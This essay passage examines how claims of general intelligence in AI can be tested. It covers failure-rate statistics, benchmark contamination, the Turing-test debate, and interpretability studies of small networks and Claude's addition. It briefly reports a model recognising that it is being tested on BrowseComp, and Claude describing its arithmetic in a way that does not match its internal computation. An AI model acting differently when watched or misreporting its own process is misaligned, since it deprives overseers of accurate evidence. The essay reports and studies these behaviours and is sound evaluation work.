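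This wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted to know whether a system's skill carries over to unfamiliar tasks, because complete testing would cover those tasks too, but nobody can test a language model completely.

### Estimating how often a system fails

Testers usually settle for estimating how often a system fails. Suppose a tester draws 300 questions at random from a large pool and the system answers all of them correctly. If it would fail on 1% of the pool, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

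This means a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would have a run this good less than one time in twenty. The chance that this particular system's failure rate is below 1% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely a low failure rate was before the test.

More generally, after *N* tests with no failures, a tester can say with confidence 1 − *δ* that the failure rate is below 1 − *δ*^(1/*N*). *CORE-RL* (2026) applies this formula to software agents that learn by trial and error. To show with 90% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below 5%, the tester needs about 45 runs without a failure. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is close to 3/*N*, which medical researchers call the rule of three. They use it when a side effect has not appeared in a drug trial, because its absence doesn't show that the drug never causes it (*Exploring the scientific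 underpinnings of investigating safety signals*).

Showing that a system almost never fails takes a very large test. "Five nines" reliability means a success rate of 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000 tries. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models up to 100,000 times on variations of the same kind of question. When the majority of eight answers was used for each try, two models never failed on several kinds of question. But a system that fails an average of once in 100,000 tries still has a 37% chance of completing 100,000 without a failure. Showing five nines with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 tries without a failure.

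A model that answers partly at random can also pass a question once and fail it the next time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that a few tries without a failure don't mean the chance of failure is zero. A model that fails a certain question 5% of the time still has about a 60% chance of answering it correctly ten times in a row.

This doesn't conflict with Moore's result, because a low failure rate is a much weaker conclusion than equivalence. If you enter 300 random codes into the lock with a six-digit code and it never opens, you can correctly conclude that it opens for fewer than 1% of codes, but you have learned almost nothing about whether it opens at all.

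A system can have a low average failure rate and still be completely unable to do some kind of task. Suppose a system fails every question on one subject, and that subject makes up 0.5% of the pool. If it answers everything else correctly, its overall failure rate is only 0.5%, and it has a 22% chance of answering 300 random questions without a mistake. This is a serious problem for tests of AGI, because a claim of generality covers the whole range of tasks. To show that the failure rate is below 1% on each of 50 kinds of task, a tester would need about 300 clean results on each, or 15,000 in all. That is possible, but only after someone has decided what the 50 kinds are.

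### When the test questions are not a fair sample

All these figures assume that the tester draws the questions from the same distribution as the inputs the conclusion covers. Shieber's calculation for the Turing test makes a similar assumption.

This condition fails when the test questions were in the model's training data, a problem AI researchers call contamination. If a model has stored the answers to 300 test questions, its perfect score on them is compatible with any failure rate on questions it wasn't trained on.

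SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs from open-source software. OpenAI published it in August 2024, and companies routinely quoted their scores on it when they released new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using it. The bugs came from public code that many AI developers use for training. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks.

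The test had another fault, which lowered scores. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks, focusing on those that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had checks that rejected working solutions. Those tasks make up at least 16% of the whole test, so a model could fix every bug and still lose 16 points or more. A score of 80% could therefore overstate or understate a model's ability.

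*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tried to measure how much the models remembered. The researchers gave each model a task's identification number and a few fragments of the bug report, but no access to the code, the fix or the checks. Human experts then judged what the model could recall and decided whether to reveal more fragments or ask for more detail. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear signs of leakage, and for more than 18% the model could recall lines of the fix or details of the checks. The 18% figure is more convincing because the 65% figure seems to include tasks where a model named only the affected file or function, which it might do from general familiarity with a popular project.

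Contamination doesn't show that a model is incapable of the task. Suppose a model copied the fix from memory for 18% of the tasks and could solve 75% of the rest. It would score 79.5%, only 4.5 points above its success rate on the tasks it hadn't memorised. But a model that remembered far more fixes and could solve far fewer tasks without them could get the same score.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) disputes that benchmark scores prove cognitive abilities. It compares SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to limit contamination. Leading models scored about 23% on Pro when it came out, while comparable models scored above 70% on Verified. But the paper concedes that Pro's tasks are deliberately longer and harder, so contamination can't account for the whole gap.

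Developers have started to check for memorised answers. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screens both Verified and Pro for tasks that its models may have memorised and leaves those tasks out of its headline scores. The designers of *SWE Atlas*, itself a coding benchmark, compared models' successful solutions with the reference solutions. On tasks that required writing software tests, the two typically shared only about 10% of their added lines. This makes word-for-word copying unlikely, but the designers acknowledge that it doesn't prove the models had never seen the answers.

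The problem has continued since OpenAI dropped the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some recent base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, can reproduce entire benchmark questions and their reference answers. Answers can also reach a model during a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test in which models search the web for obscure information and may find the answers in papers and blog posts about the test. When a model recognises that it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did there, its outputs may not show how it behaves at other times.

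Even if a model has never seen the questions and doesn't recognise the test, its later inputs may differ from those in the test, which is called distribution shift. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites MaxxBench, a benchmark that makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of familiar programming tasks. On the 89 tasks it shares with the original benchmark, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

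The paper interprets these falls as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the models learned details of the familiar tasks that don't carry over to the changed ones. That is plausible, but the changes could also have made some tasks harder. Both models kept about four-fifths of their original success rate, so it is very unlikely that they were only repeating stored solutions. But a tester who used the original scores to predict performance on the changed tasks would have overestimated it by 13 to 16 percentage points, even though the changes were small.

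An AGI claim covers a much wider range of tasks, including some that nobody has thought of yet. There is no complete list of them and no agreement on how much each should count, so a tester can't draw a random sample. Benchmark designers choose the tasks, often because those tasks are easy to write down and mark. Three hundred correct answers are good evidence that the system could answer other questions the same designers might have written in the same way. To extend the conclusion to the other tasks the claim covers, you need further reason to think the system's ability carries over, such as knowledge of how it works or good results on tasks chosen to be unfamiliar.

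## If behaviour is enough to judge other people, why not machines?

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and knew that it had written it. Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that nobody can show that even another person meets this demand. In its extreme form, the demand means that the only way to be sure that a machine or a person thinks is to be that machine or person. Turing allowed that this position, known as solipsism, might be the most logical view to hold, but people instead adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

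Turing didn't believe Jefferson was really a solipsist. He thought Jefferson would accept the kind of evidence that examiners use in an oral exam to tell whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Turing imagined such an exam for a machine that has written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine says nobody would like the comparison. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. A gramophone record could recite the sonnet but couldn't answer these questions, because each one depends on the previous answer.

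Everyone treats good answers under questioning as evidence of thought in other people, so anyone who refuses to do so for machines needs a reason. Block's lookup table doesn't refute this argument, which requires only that good answers be evidence of thought. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) quotes a version by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. If you had written to a pen-pal all your life, you would not need to see them to infer that they had a mind, so it would be arbitrary to deny a mind to a machine that wrote the same letters just because it was a machine.

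Turing conceded that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would fail his game, so failure proves little. He also noticed that people tend to withdraw credit once they hear how a machine does something, because any such method must be mechanical and so strikes them as "really rather base".

### The case that AGI has already arrived

In February 2026 four researchers at the University of California San Diego applied this reasoning to current language models. In their *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. Maudlin was attacking this commentary when he called the size of the lookup table "beside the point".

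They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and divide it into breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means doing well in those domains rather than engaging with them superficially. They give no exact threshold because they think any threshold would be arbitrary. Instead, they use the clear cases of people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it however well they multiply.

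Erika Johnson, who wrote about the article for the university, says that under its criteria a system need not be perfect, master every field, work the way a human brain does or surpass people. Chen, the lead author, told her that no human knows everything or solves every problem, and that people who demand this of a machine confuse general intelligence with superintelligence.

The method of judging machines by their behaviour comes from Turing. In a passage quoted by Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues point out that people judge whether others understand something by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. They add that no single test settles the matter and that the evidence accumulates. They sort this evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier covers gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problems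 in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. They judged that the leading models of early 2026 had reached the first two tiers.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation. Suppose a student correctly answers unfamiliar questions in algebra, geometry and probability. The student might have guessed one answer or seen one exam in advance, but as the correct answers accumulate, the simplest explanation for all of them is that the student understands mathematics.

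Chen and colleagues also answer a series of objections, several of which readers quoted and disputed under the Daily Nous post. One objection is that language models have no bodies. Chen and colleagues reply that we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. Another is that models don't set their own goals, to which they reply that the Oracle of Delphi also answered only when asked. They compare the things models make up to people's false memories. In response to the objection that models need far more examples than a child does, they say that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year. Finally, they argue that having an internal picture of the world, which critics say models lack, requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were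 different.

In most of these replies, they either dismiss the missing feature as something humans happen to have, or redefine it as an ability that a system can show by answering questions. The Hawking reply seems right about intelligence in general. But Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, noticed that they had defined *general* intelligence by the range of things humans can do, and then called it an anthropocentric bias to count the things humans do with their bodies. They can answer that their definition covers only "almost all cognitive tasks", but that answer depends heavily on which tasks they call cognitive. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, complains that they never explain the word. If a cognitive task is just one that requires intelligence, the definition is circular.

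Maudlin used Block's table against the same opening definition, which the table would meet for any task done through a keyboard. Chen and colleagues' inference can hold without that definition, though, because a table that nobody could build isn't a possible explanation of what an actual language model does. Chen and colleagues still have to rule out a much smaller mixture of memorised answers and rules of thumb. They can do that only if the tasks vary so much, and differ so much from the training data, that no such mixture would cover them.

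### The 73% result

Part of the evidence for the lowest tier comes from an experiment at the same university. Its first results came out in March 2025, and Jones and Bergen (2026) report the final version in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. (Benjamin Bergen is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* article.) Each interrogator exchanged text messages with two hidden partners at the same time, one a person and one a machine. After five minutes the interrogator had to say which was the person.

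Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games when a prompt told it to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With the same prompt, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 was picked in 56%. Without the persona, the rates were 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa-3.1. The two baselines were ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s, which was picked in 23% of its games, and GPT-4o, which played without a persona and was picked in 21%.

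These figures are good evidence that a suitably prompted model can pass for a stranger online, but poor evidence about intelligence. GPT-4.5 had the same abilities with or without its shy persona, yet the persona doubled its success rate. GPT-4o could write working programs and ELIZA could only rephrase users' sentences, but ELIZA scored slightly higher. A perfect imitation of a person should win only half its games, because the interrogator could not tell the two apart. GPT-4.5 won 73%, so the interrogators must have been relying on misleading cues.

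In the final version of Jones and Bergen's paper, three systems won at least 50% of their games, and according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, models also passed in 15-minute conversations. But Jones and Bergen themselves say the results raise questions about how good a measure of intelligence the test is.

Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. News reports often treat this figure as the pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it was only a forecast. Turing's criterion was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with the machine as with a man pretending to be a woman. GPT-4.5 met the forecast even without its persona, with interrogators right 64% of the time. So did the chatbots in a much larger experiment described in *Who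 are you?*, in which more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats with a single partner. Players talking to a bot recognised it only 60% of the time.

*RogueAI* (2026) reports that models now routinely pass the test in casual settings, but few researchers take that as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense. According to the paper, the test relied on the assumption that fluent, fitting text is a "scarce signal" of thought, which no longer holds. The assumption does fail for small talk, but it may still hold for Turing's oral exam, where the examiner knows the subject and keeps pressing on the answers. Chen and colleagues' case depends mainly on the expert tier, so losing the 73% figure would not weaken it much.

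### Does "it predicts tokens" explain anything?

Alfredo Vannacci of the University of Florence argues in a reply in *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (2026), that we can't judge people and language models on equal terms, as if both were sealed boxes. We attribute intelligence to people, Vannacci says, because we have no other explanation for what they do, and the concept of intelligence comes from the human case. But engineers designed and built language models, and know that they operate by "statistical optimization of token prediction". (A token is a word or a piece of a word.) In Vannacci's view, that mechanism is enough to explain the outputs, so there is nothing left for intelligence to explain. *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version in Italian, adds that a model's enormous complexity makes it hard to trace how it reached a particular answer, but doesn't make the model mysterious.

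The description "it predicts tokens" is true of a language model whichever method it uses to add, so we can't use it to predict what the model will do with a new sum. In a sample dialogue in Turing's famous paper, the interrogator asks for 34957 plus 70764. The witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. A language model given the same sum might repeat the mistake because it has stored that line from the paper. It might estimate the size of the answer and get the last digit by a separate rule, or it might add column by column and carry correctly. In all three cases it is predicting tokens, as its training optimised it to do.

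Grzankowski and colleagues argue that "predicting the next token" covers many different tasks. Filling in the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both token prediction and a small exercise in logic. We can't tell whether a model learned to reason or learned a shortcut just from knowing that it was trained on such exercises. In their view, describing a model as a token predictor can account for any output after the fact, but it doesn't help predict what the output will be. The hypothesis that a model can reason about other people's beliefs does imply that it should do well on other puzzles about beliefs, so a tester could show that hypothesis to be false.

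Natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners survive and reproduce. That explains a good deal about why people have brains, but nobody could work out from it whether a particular person does long division or looks up the answer. Similarly, Vannacci knows what the training rewarded and how the network passes numbers along, but he can't work out from that what procedures the training produced. Leon Bergen, one of the four San Diego researchers, told Erika Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. Turing had wanted to allow for machines like this. He said that engineers might build a machine that works without being able to describe satisfactorily how it operates, because they had used a largely experimental method.

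Vannacci's description of the mechanism is also incomplete. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, pointed out that recent models do much more than imitate text. Developers also have them attempt many problems with checkable answers, and reinforce the reasoning that leads to correct answers.

Applying Vannacci's standard to people causes more trouble. Neurons pass signals to one another according to the laws of chemistry and physics, and in principle a complete account of that activity would explain every word a person says. Few of us would conclude that the person hadn't been thinking. Grzankowski and colleagues say that anyone who thinks the low-level explanation rules out the psychological one must either accept that it does so for humans too or explain why it does so only for machines. *A Philosophical Introduction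 to Language Models* (2024) calls the mistake the "Redescription Fallacy". A critic commits it by describing a system's operations in simple non-mental terms and inferring that the system can't do what minds do. Whether it can depends on whether those operations, properly organised, carry out the same processes.

Vannacci replies that people would still count as intelligent even if neuroscientists fully explained the brain, because the concept of intelligence was modelled on people. But this doesn't show why a known mechanism should count against anything else. If he credits people with intelligence because we have no better explanation of their behaviour yet, their intelligence would depend on our not having found one.

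Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but that to establish it we would need evidence that a system's behaviour "cannot be fully accounted for" by its known mechanism. If this requirement is taken literally, no program could meet it, because any output from a model, even a proof that no living mathematician could find, comes from the network its developers trained.

A more modest argument succeeds. Developers trained these models on what intelligent people wrote, so some outputs would look human whether or not the models were intelligent. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this kind of argument for consciousness. A model trained on millions of descriptions of pain will describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any, so its training is a serious alternative explanation. Training is a much weaker explanation when a model correctly solves a problem that nobody had solved in its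 training text. The strength of the argument therefore depends on the output, and critics have to make it separately for each ability.

### What we know about the speaker

Maudlin's objection is better than Vannacci's because he doesn't claim that the mechanism leaves nothing to explain. He accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour as the best explanation of it, but says the inference has to use all the available information, including who or what produced the behaviour. That a speaker is a human being with a normal brain, and isn't cheating with a phone, is in his words "very, very relevant". Maudlin therefore thinks that judging people and machines differently on the same behaviour is ordinary reasoning from evidence, while Chen and colleagues consider it an unfair double standard.

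He compares it to buying fruit. In a grocery shop, you can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If you learned that many people had spent a lot of time making imitation fruit, and that the shop might stock some, a glance would no longer be enough. The apples would look the same, and only your background knowledge would have changed.

Under Bayes' rule, the odds on a hypothesis after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a set of exam answers is ten times more likely to come from something that understands the subject than from something that doesn't. Suppose also that your starting odds are 99 to 1 that a human candidate understands it and 1 to 99 that a machine does. The same answers then leave you at 990 to 1 for the human and 10 to 99, or about 9%, for the machine.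 Applying the same rule to humans and machines can therefore lead to opposite verdicts from identical transcripts, without any bias.

But the same arithmetic limits what Maudlin can conclude from this. Two more equally strong pieces of evidence would raise the machine's odds to 1,000 to 99, or about 91%. A low starting probability is a reason to ask for more evidence, but not to ignore all of it unless that probability is zero.

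Chen and colleagues rely on evidence accumulating, which happens only if each new piece is independent of the earlier ones. If a model has seen an exam in training, a second correct answer adds almost no evidence to the first, because having seen the exam explains both. A thousand questions in one format may provide less evidence than five in formats that nobody prepared the model for.

Background knowledge also lets us infer one ability from another. When a person passes a bar exam, we assume that they can follow a client's story, notice that a date makes no sense and remember the conversation the next day. Nobody tests for these things, because almost everyone who can pass the exam can do them. Language models' abilities are more uneven, so we can infer less from an exam score about what else they can do. Maudlin doesn't put it this way, but this is probably the most useful version of his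 point for AGI, because calling a system general means making a claim about abilities that nobody has tested.

Maudlin also asks for more than his fruit example supports. He says that we attribute intelligence to others when we think they are doing something "appropriately similar to what we do", not just producing the same outputs, though he admits that we don't know how we do it. He would be more willing to credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence than a computer, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did, without a large team of engineers. So the similarity he has in mind doesn't depend on having neurons. An evolutionary origin makes imitation less likely, but it is only indirect evidence. If you cut open the suspicious apple and found flesh and pips, you would stop worrying about where it came from.

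Feser goes further than Maudlin and rejects inference to the best explanation altogether. He compares a language model to a stage magician. Nobody weighs evidence about whether Penn and Teller do real magic, because we know they use sleight of hand, which can only imitate magic, however good the show. In the same way, he says, computers respond only to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning, so they can only simulate intelligence.

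This is close to Searle's Chinese room argument, and it has the same weakness as an answer to Chen and colleagues. Everyone agrees that hidden mirrors aren't magic, but whether a mechanical process can amount to reasoning is disputed, and people who think brains are mechanical believe that it already has. A reader of Feser's blog also asked him, in effect, what difference it would make in practice if machines could do every human job and make scientific discoveries unaided. A simulated accountant can produce a correctly completed tax return, whereas a simulated rainstorm produces no rain.

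Salvaggio (2026) makes a more practical complaint in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Turing proposed language as a sign of thought when nobody was building machines to produce it. Salvaggio argues that engineers have since made language a design target, and that "it is circular reasoning to use the same tests to build and to evaluate" a system. This is right about any particular test that developers train for, but it's not a reason to distrust every test. A driving test, for example, remains informative even though driving schools teach people to pass it, as long as the examiner chooses the route.

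### Like answers from unlike processes

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, also replied to Chen and colleagues in *Nature*. They argue at greater length in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Chen and colleagues have repeated the mistake of behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied behaviour without reference to internal mental states. Cognitive psychologists later showed that very different processes can lead to similar behaviour.

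One of their examples is a 1964 experiment in which Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then do the same with photographs they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that this doesn't imply abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond the trained context. The example is useful because the pigeons did pass a test on new material. A tester who kept using new photographs would have missed the limits of their ability, which a different kind of task would soon have shown.

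Their main modern evidence is a 2025 study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence about a source was thin or mixed, the human raters often lowered their confidence or declined to give a firm judgment, citing the uncertainty or the consequences of being wrong. The models tended to give confident ratings even when the researchers had told them the evidence was uncertain.

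Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models judge by a different process, and they are probably right. But they found the difference in the outputs, by comparing confidence and stated reasons as well as final labels, on both hard and easy cases. The study is an argument against output tests that score only the final answer, but it also shows that outputs can reveal a difference in process.

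The same goes for their strongest evidence against benchmarks. They cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, but became unstable when the questions changed slightly. A model that gives the right diagnosis without the information a doctor would need must be getting the answer from somewhere else. Testers discovered this by removing the information, without looking inside the model. The paper's economic evidence is weak. It cites an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms get meaningful returns from AI. Both results depend on prices, habits and regulation as well as on what the models can do.

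Testers have to interpret failures as carefully as successes. Grzankowski and colleagues use an old distinction in linguistics between competence, what someone is able to do, and performance, what they do on a given occasion. Language models became notorious for miscounting the letter *r* in "strawberry". But a model may receive that word as three chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters, in which case the mistake has more to do with the form of the input than with poor reasoning.

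They also discuss a riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy because "that boy is my son", although the boy's father has just died in a car crash. The surgeon is his mother. Models used to give this answer even when someone rewrote the riddle so that the mother had died. People also make mistakes that look like pure repetition. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah. Psychologists conclude from this that people sometimes answer a familiar question before they have finished reading it, not that they can't reason. One spectacular mistake is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks some ability. To show that it does, a critic needs a pattern of failures that poor input, distraction and haste don't explain.

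### What would change their minds?

Feser regards his view as a point about concepts, so he would accept no behaviour as evidence against it. Maudlin answered "No, of course not" when a commenter on Daily Nous asked him whether a machine could ever perform so well that he would call it intelligent on its outputs alone.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues criticise behaviourism, but a tester could check most of what they ask for without looking inside the system. They want reliable performance on unfamiliar tasks, skill that carries over from one field to another without special tuning, resistance to systematic failure, and persistent goals. They wrote early in 2026 that current models fell short on all of these. That claim is about the models of the time and might not hold for better ones, whereas no new model could prove Feser wrong.

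Chen and colleagues' claim could also be refuted, though less easily than it might seem. They reject the objection that language models merely recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. If models did fail, across most fields, on new problems that ordinary people can solve, that would count heavily against the claim. But Chen and colleagues have decided in advance that slow learning, false statements, and the lack of a body or of independent goals don't count. Each exclusion is defensible, but together they leave a critic with rather few kinds of failure to point to.

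Commenters on the blog Leiter Reports tried to agree on what would convince a sceptic that an AI system was intelligent. One suggested that many people would lose much of their hesitation if a machine could reliably handle every detail of every non-manual job and social interaction, which no single human could do. Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs the blog, offered a narrower case. Law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Leiter's explanation is that the models learn from written opinions, and judges often leave their real reasons, such as political preferences or views on social policy, out of them. A commenter agreed that the models behave this way but disagreed with Leiter about what it showed, arguing that they were ignorant, not unintelligent.

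If intelligence means reaching the answer in an appropriately similar way, as Maudlin holds, then evidence about how a model reaches its answers should count for or against its intelligence. Vannacci called the human mind the only real black box, but in one respect that helps Vannacci's opponents. Researchers can record every number inside a language model while it works on a sum, change some of them and run the same sum again, which nobody can do with a living brain.

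## Do trained AI models reach the same answers by different internal routes?

Yes, and the clearest cases are networks so small that researchers can check every possible question and then look inside.

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by its weights (the parameters that training adjusts), adds up the results and applies a simple operation, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the numbers that pass between layers, called activations, change with the input. Researchers can record the activations for thousands of inputs and look for patterns. They commonly use a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates some quantity, such as a planet's position, from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not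 that the network uses it. To test that, researchers suppress or replace some of the activations and see whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so on a twelve-hour clock, 10 plus 3 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add on a clock with 59 positions. There are only 59 × 59, or 3,481, possible sums, so it is easy to test them all. Many of the networks reached perfect accuracy, but they didn't all add in the same way.

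Some networks used a method that Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The network places the numbers around a circle, so each one has an angle. It adds the angles of the two input numbers, which involves multiplying the coordinates of their points, and gives the number at the resulting angle.

Other networks use a stranger method, called the Pizza. They also place the numbers around a circle, but then they take the point halfway between the two numbers being added, which lies inside the circle. On a clock face, the halfway point between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, as does the one between 12 and 4. The halfway point between 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and their halfway points all lie on the straight line through 2 and 8. For pairs that add up to 5, the halfway points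 lie on a slightly different line, which runs from midway between 2 and 3 to midway between 8 and 9. The network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the halfway point is closest to, which is the same as working out which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in.

This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. On the twelve-hour clock, 5 and 11 add up to 4, and 4 and 10 add up to 2, but both halfway points are at the centre. With 59 positions, no two numbers are exactly opposite, though some come close. The networks avoid this problem by using several circles that space the numbers differently, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is not on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%; with three circles, it was 91.4%. A Clock network with three circles got every sum right.

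These networks give every possible answer a score and choose the highest-scoring one. In a Pizza network, unlike a Clock network, the correct answer's score depends strongly on how far apart the two numbers are, because the halfway point between distant numbers is near the centre. Once the researchers had isolated a circle in one network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. So a tester could tell the two methods apart from all the scores without looking inside the network, but not from the answers alone, even after asking all 3,481 questions.

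Whether a network learned the Clock or the Pizza depended on details of its design. The networks were transformers, the type behind current language models, which have a mechanism called attention that controls how much each part of the input contributes and can be used to multiply. Networks tended to learn the Clock when attention was strong and the Pizza when it was weak, with quite a sharp change between the two. Some networks seemed to mix both methods. Only about a third of the accurate one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and Zhong and colleagues left the methods of the rest for later work.

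McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which you can often identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when you divide it by 7 and 10 when you divide it by 13, it must be 10. In their account, each circle narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and only the right answer fits well on every circle. They found this pattern in several kinds of network with one to four layers. They compare the two versions to a standard search algorithm that two programmers write with different data structures.

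Whether two networks use the same process therefore depends on how much detail you include. A Clock network and a Pizza network use the same algorithm by McCracken and colleagues' standard, but they are not strongly equivalent by Pylyshyn's, which requires the same basic operations, because the Clock multiplies its inputs and the Pizza only needs absolute values. This difference hardly matters to someone worried about narrow competence, who would be more concerned about a network that had simply stored the answers, because both methods work for every sum.

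A network can learn to answer its training questions long before it can answer new ones. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on division modulo 97 (arithmetic on a clock with 97 positions). It got at least 99% of its training questions right in fewer than 1,000 steps, but for tens of thousands of steps after that it got almost none of the questions it hadn't seen. After about 79,000 steps, it answered at least 99% of those correctly too. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". The general method seems to form gradually before the jump, but a tester who used only the training questions would have seen neither the gradual change nor the jump.

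Grokking also changes how much evidence each correct answer provides. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a single structure produces all of a network's correct answers after grokking, so each one is evidence that the network will get others right. Before grokking, a correct answer to one question is very weak evidence about the next. Chen and colleagues' case for AGI relies on evidence accumulating across correct answers, so it depends partly on whether a language model has grokked the subject being tested, and a model may well have grokked some subjects but not others.

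### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Language models are too large for anyone to work through every weight and calculation, and their neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things at once. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore built a more readable stand-in for Anthropic's small 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The stand-in has 30 million "features", each of which tends to become active for one recognisable thing, such as a word, a topic or a number ending in 6. The researchers traced which features led to a particular answer, then suppressed or swapped those features in Haiku itself to check whether the answer changed as expected.

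When Claude adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths at the same time. One path estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, and arrives at "near 92". The other path uses only the last digits to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They also traced the computation in that conversation and found the same features and the same two paths as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them during training. The schoolbook method would also have given 95, so a reader of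 the conversation would have no reason to doubt Claude's explanation.

Claude's method is partly a lookup table, because Claude has memorised the sums of single digits, as most people have, but it doesn't store all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. It combines an estimate of the sum with the sum's last digit, which gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, including for sums that Claude never saw in training.

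Claude also uses parts of this method outside arithmetic exercises, so it doesn't have a completely separate method for each kind of text. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 became active in a table of astronomical measurements, where Claude had to predict that a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It also became active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes an addition module that is closer to McCracken and colleagues' account. It places numbers on several circles and, for 6 + 8, works out the remainders after dividing by 2, 5 and 10 in parallel before combining them.

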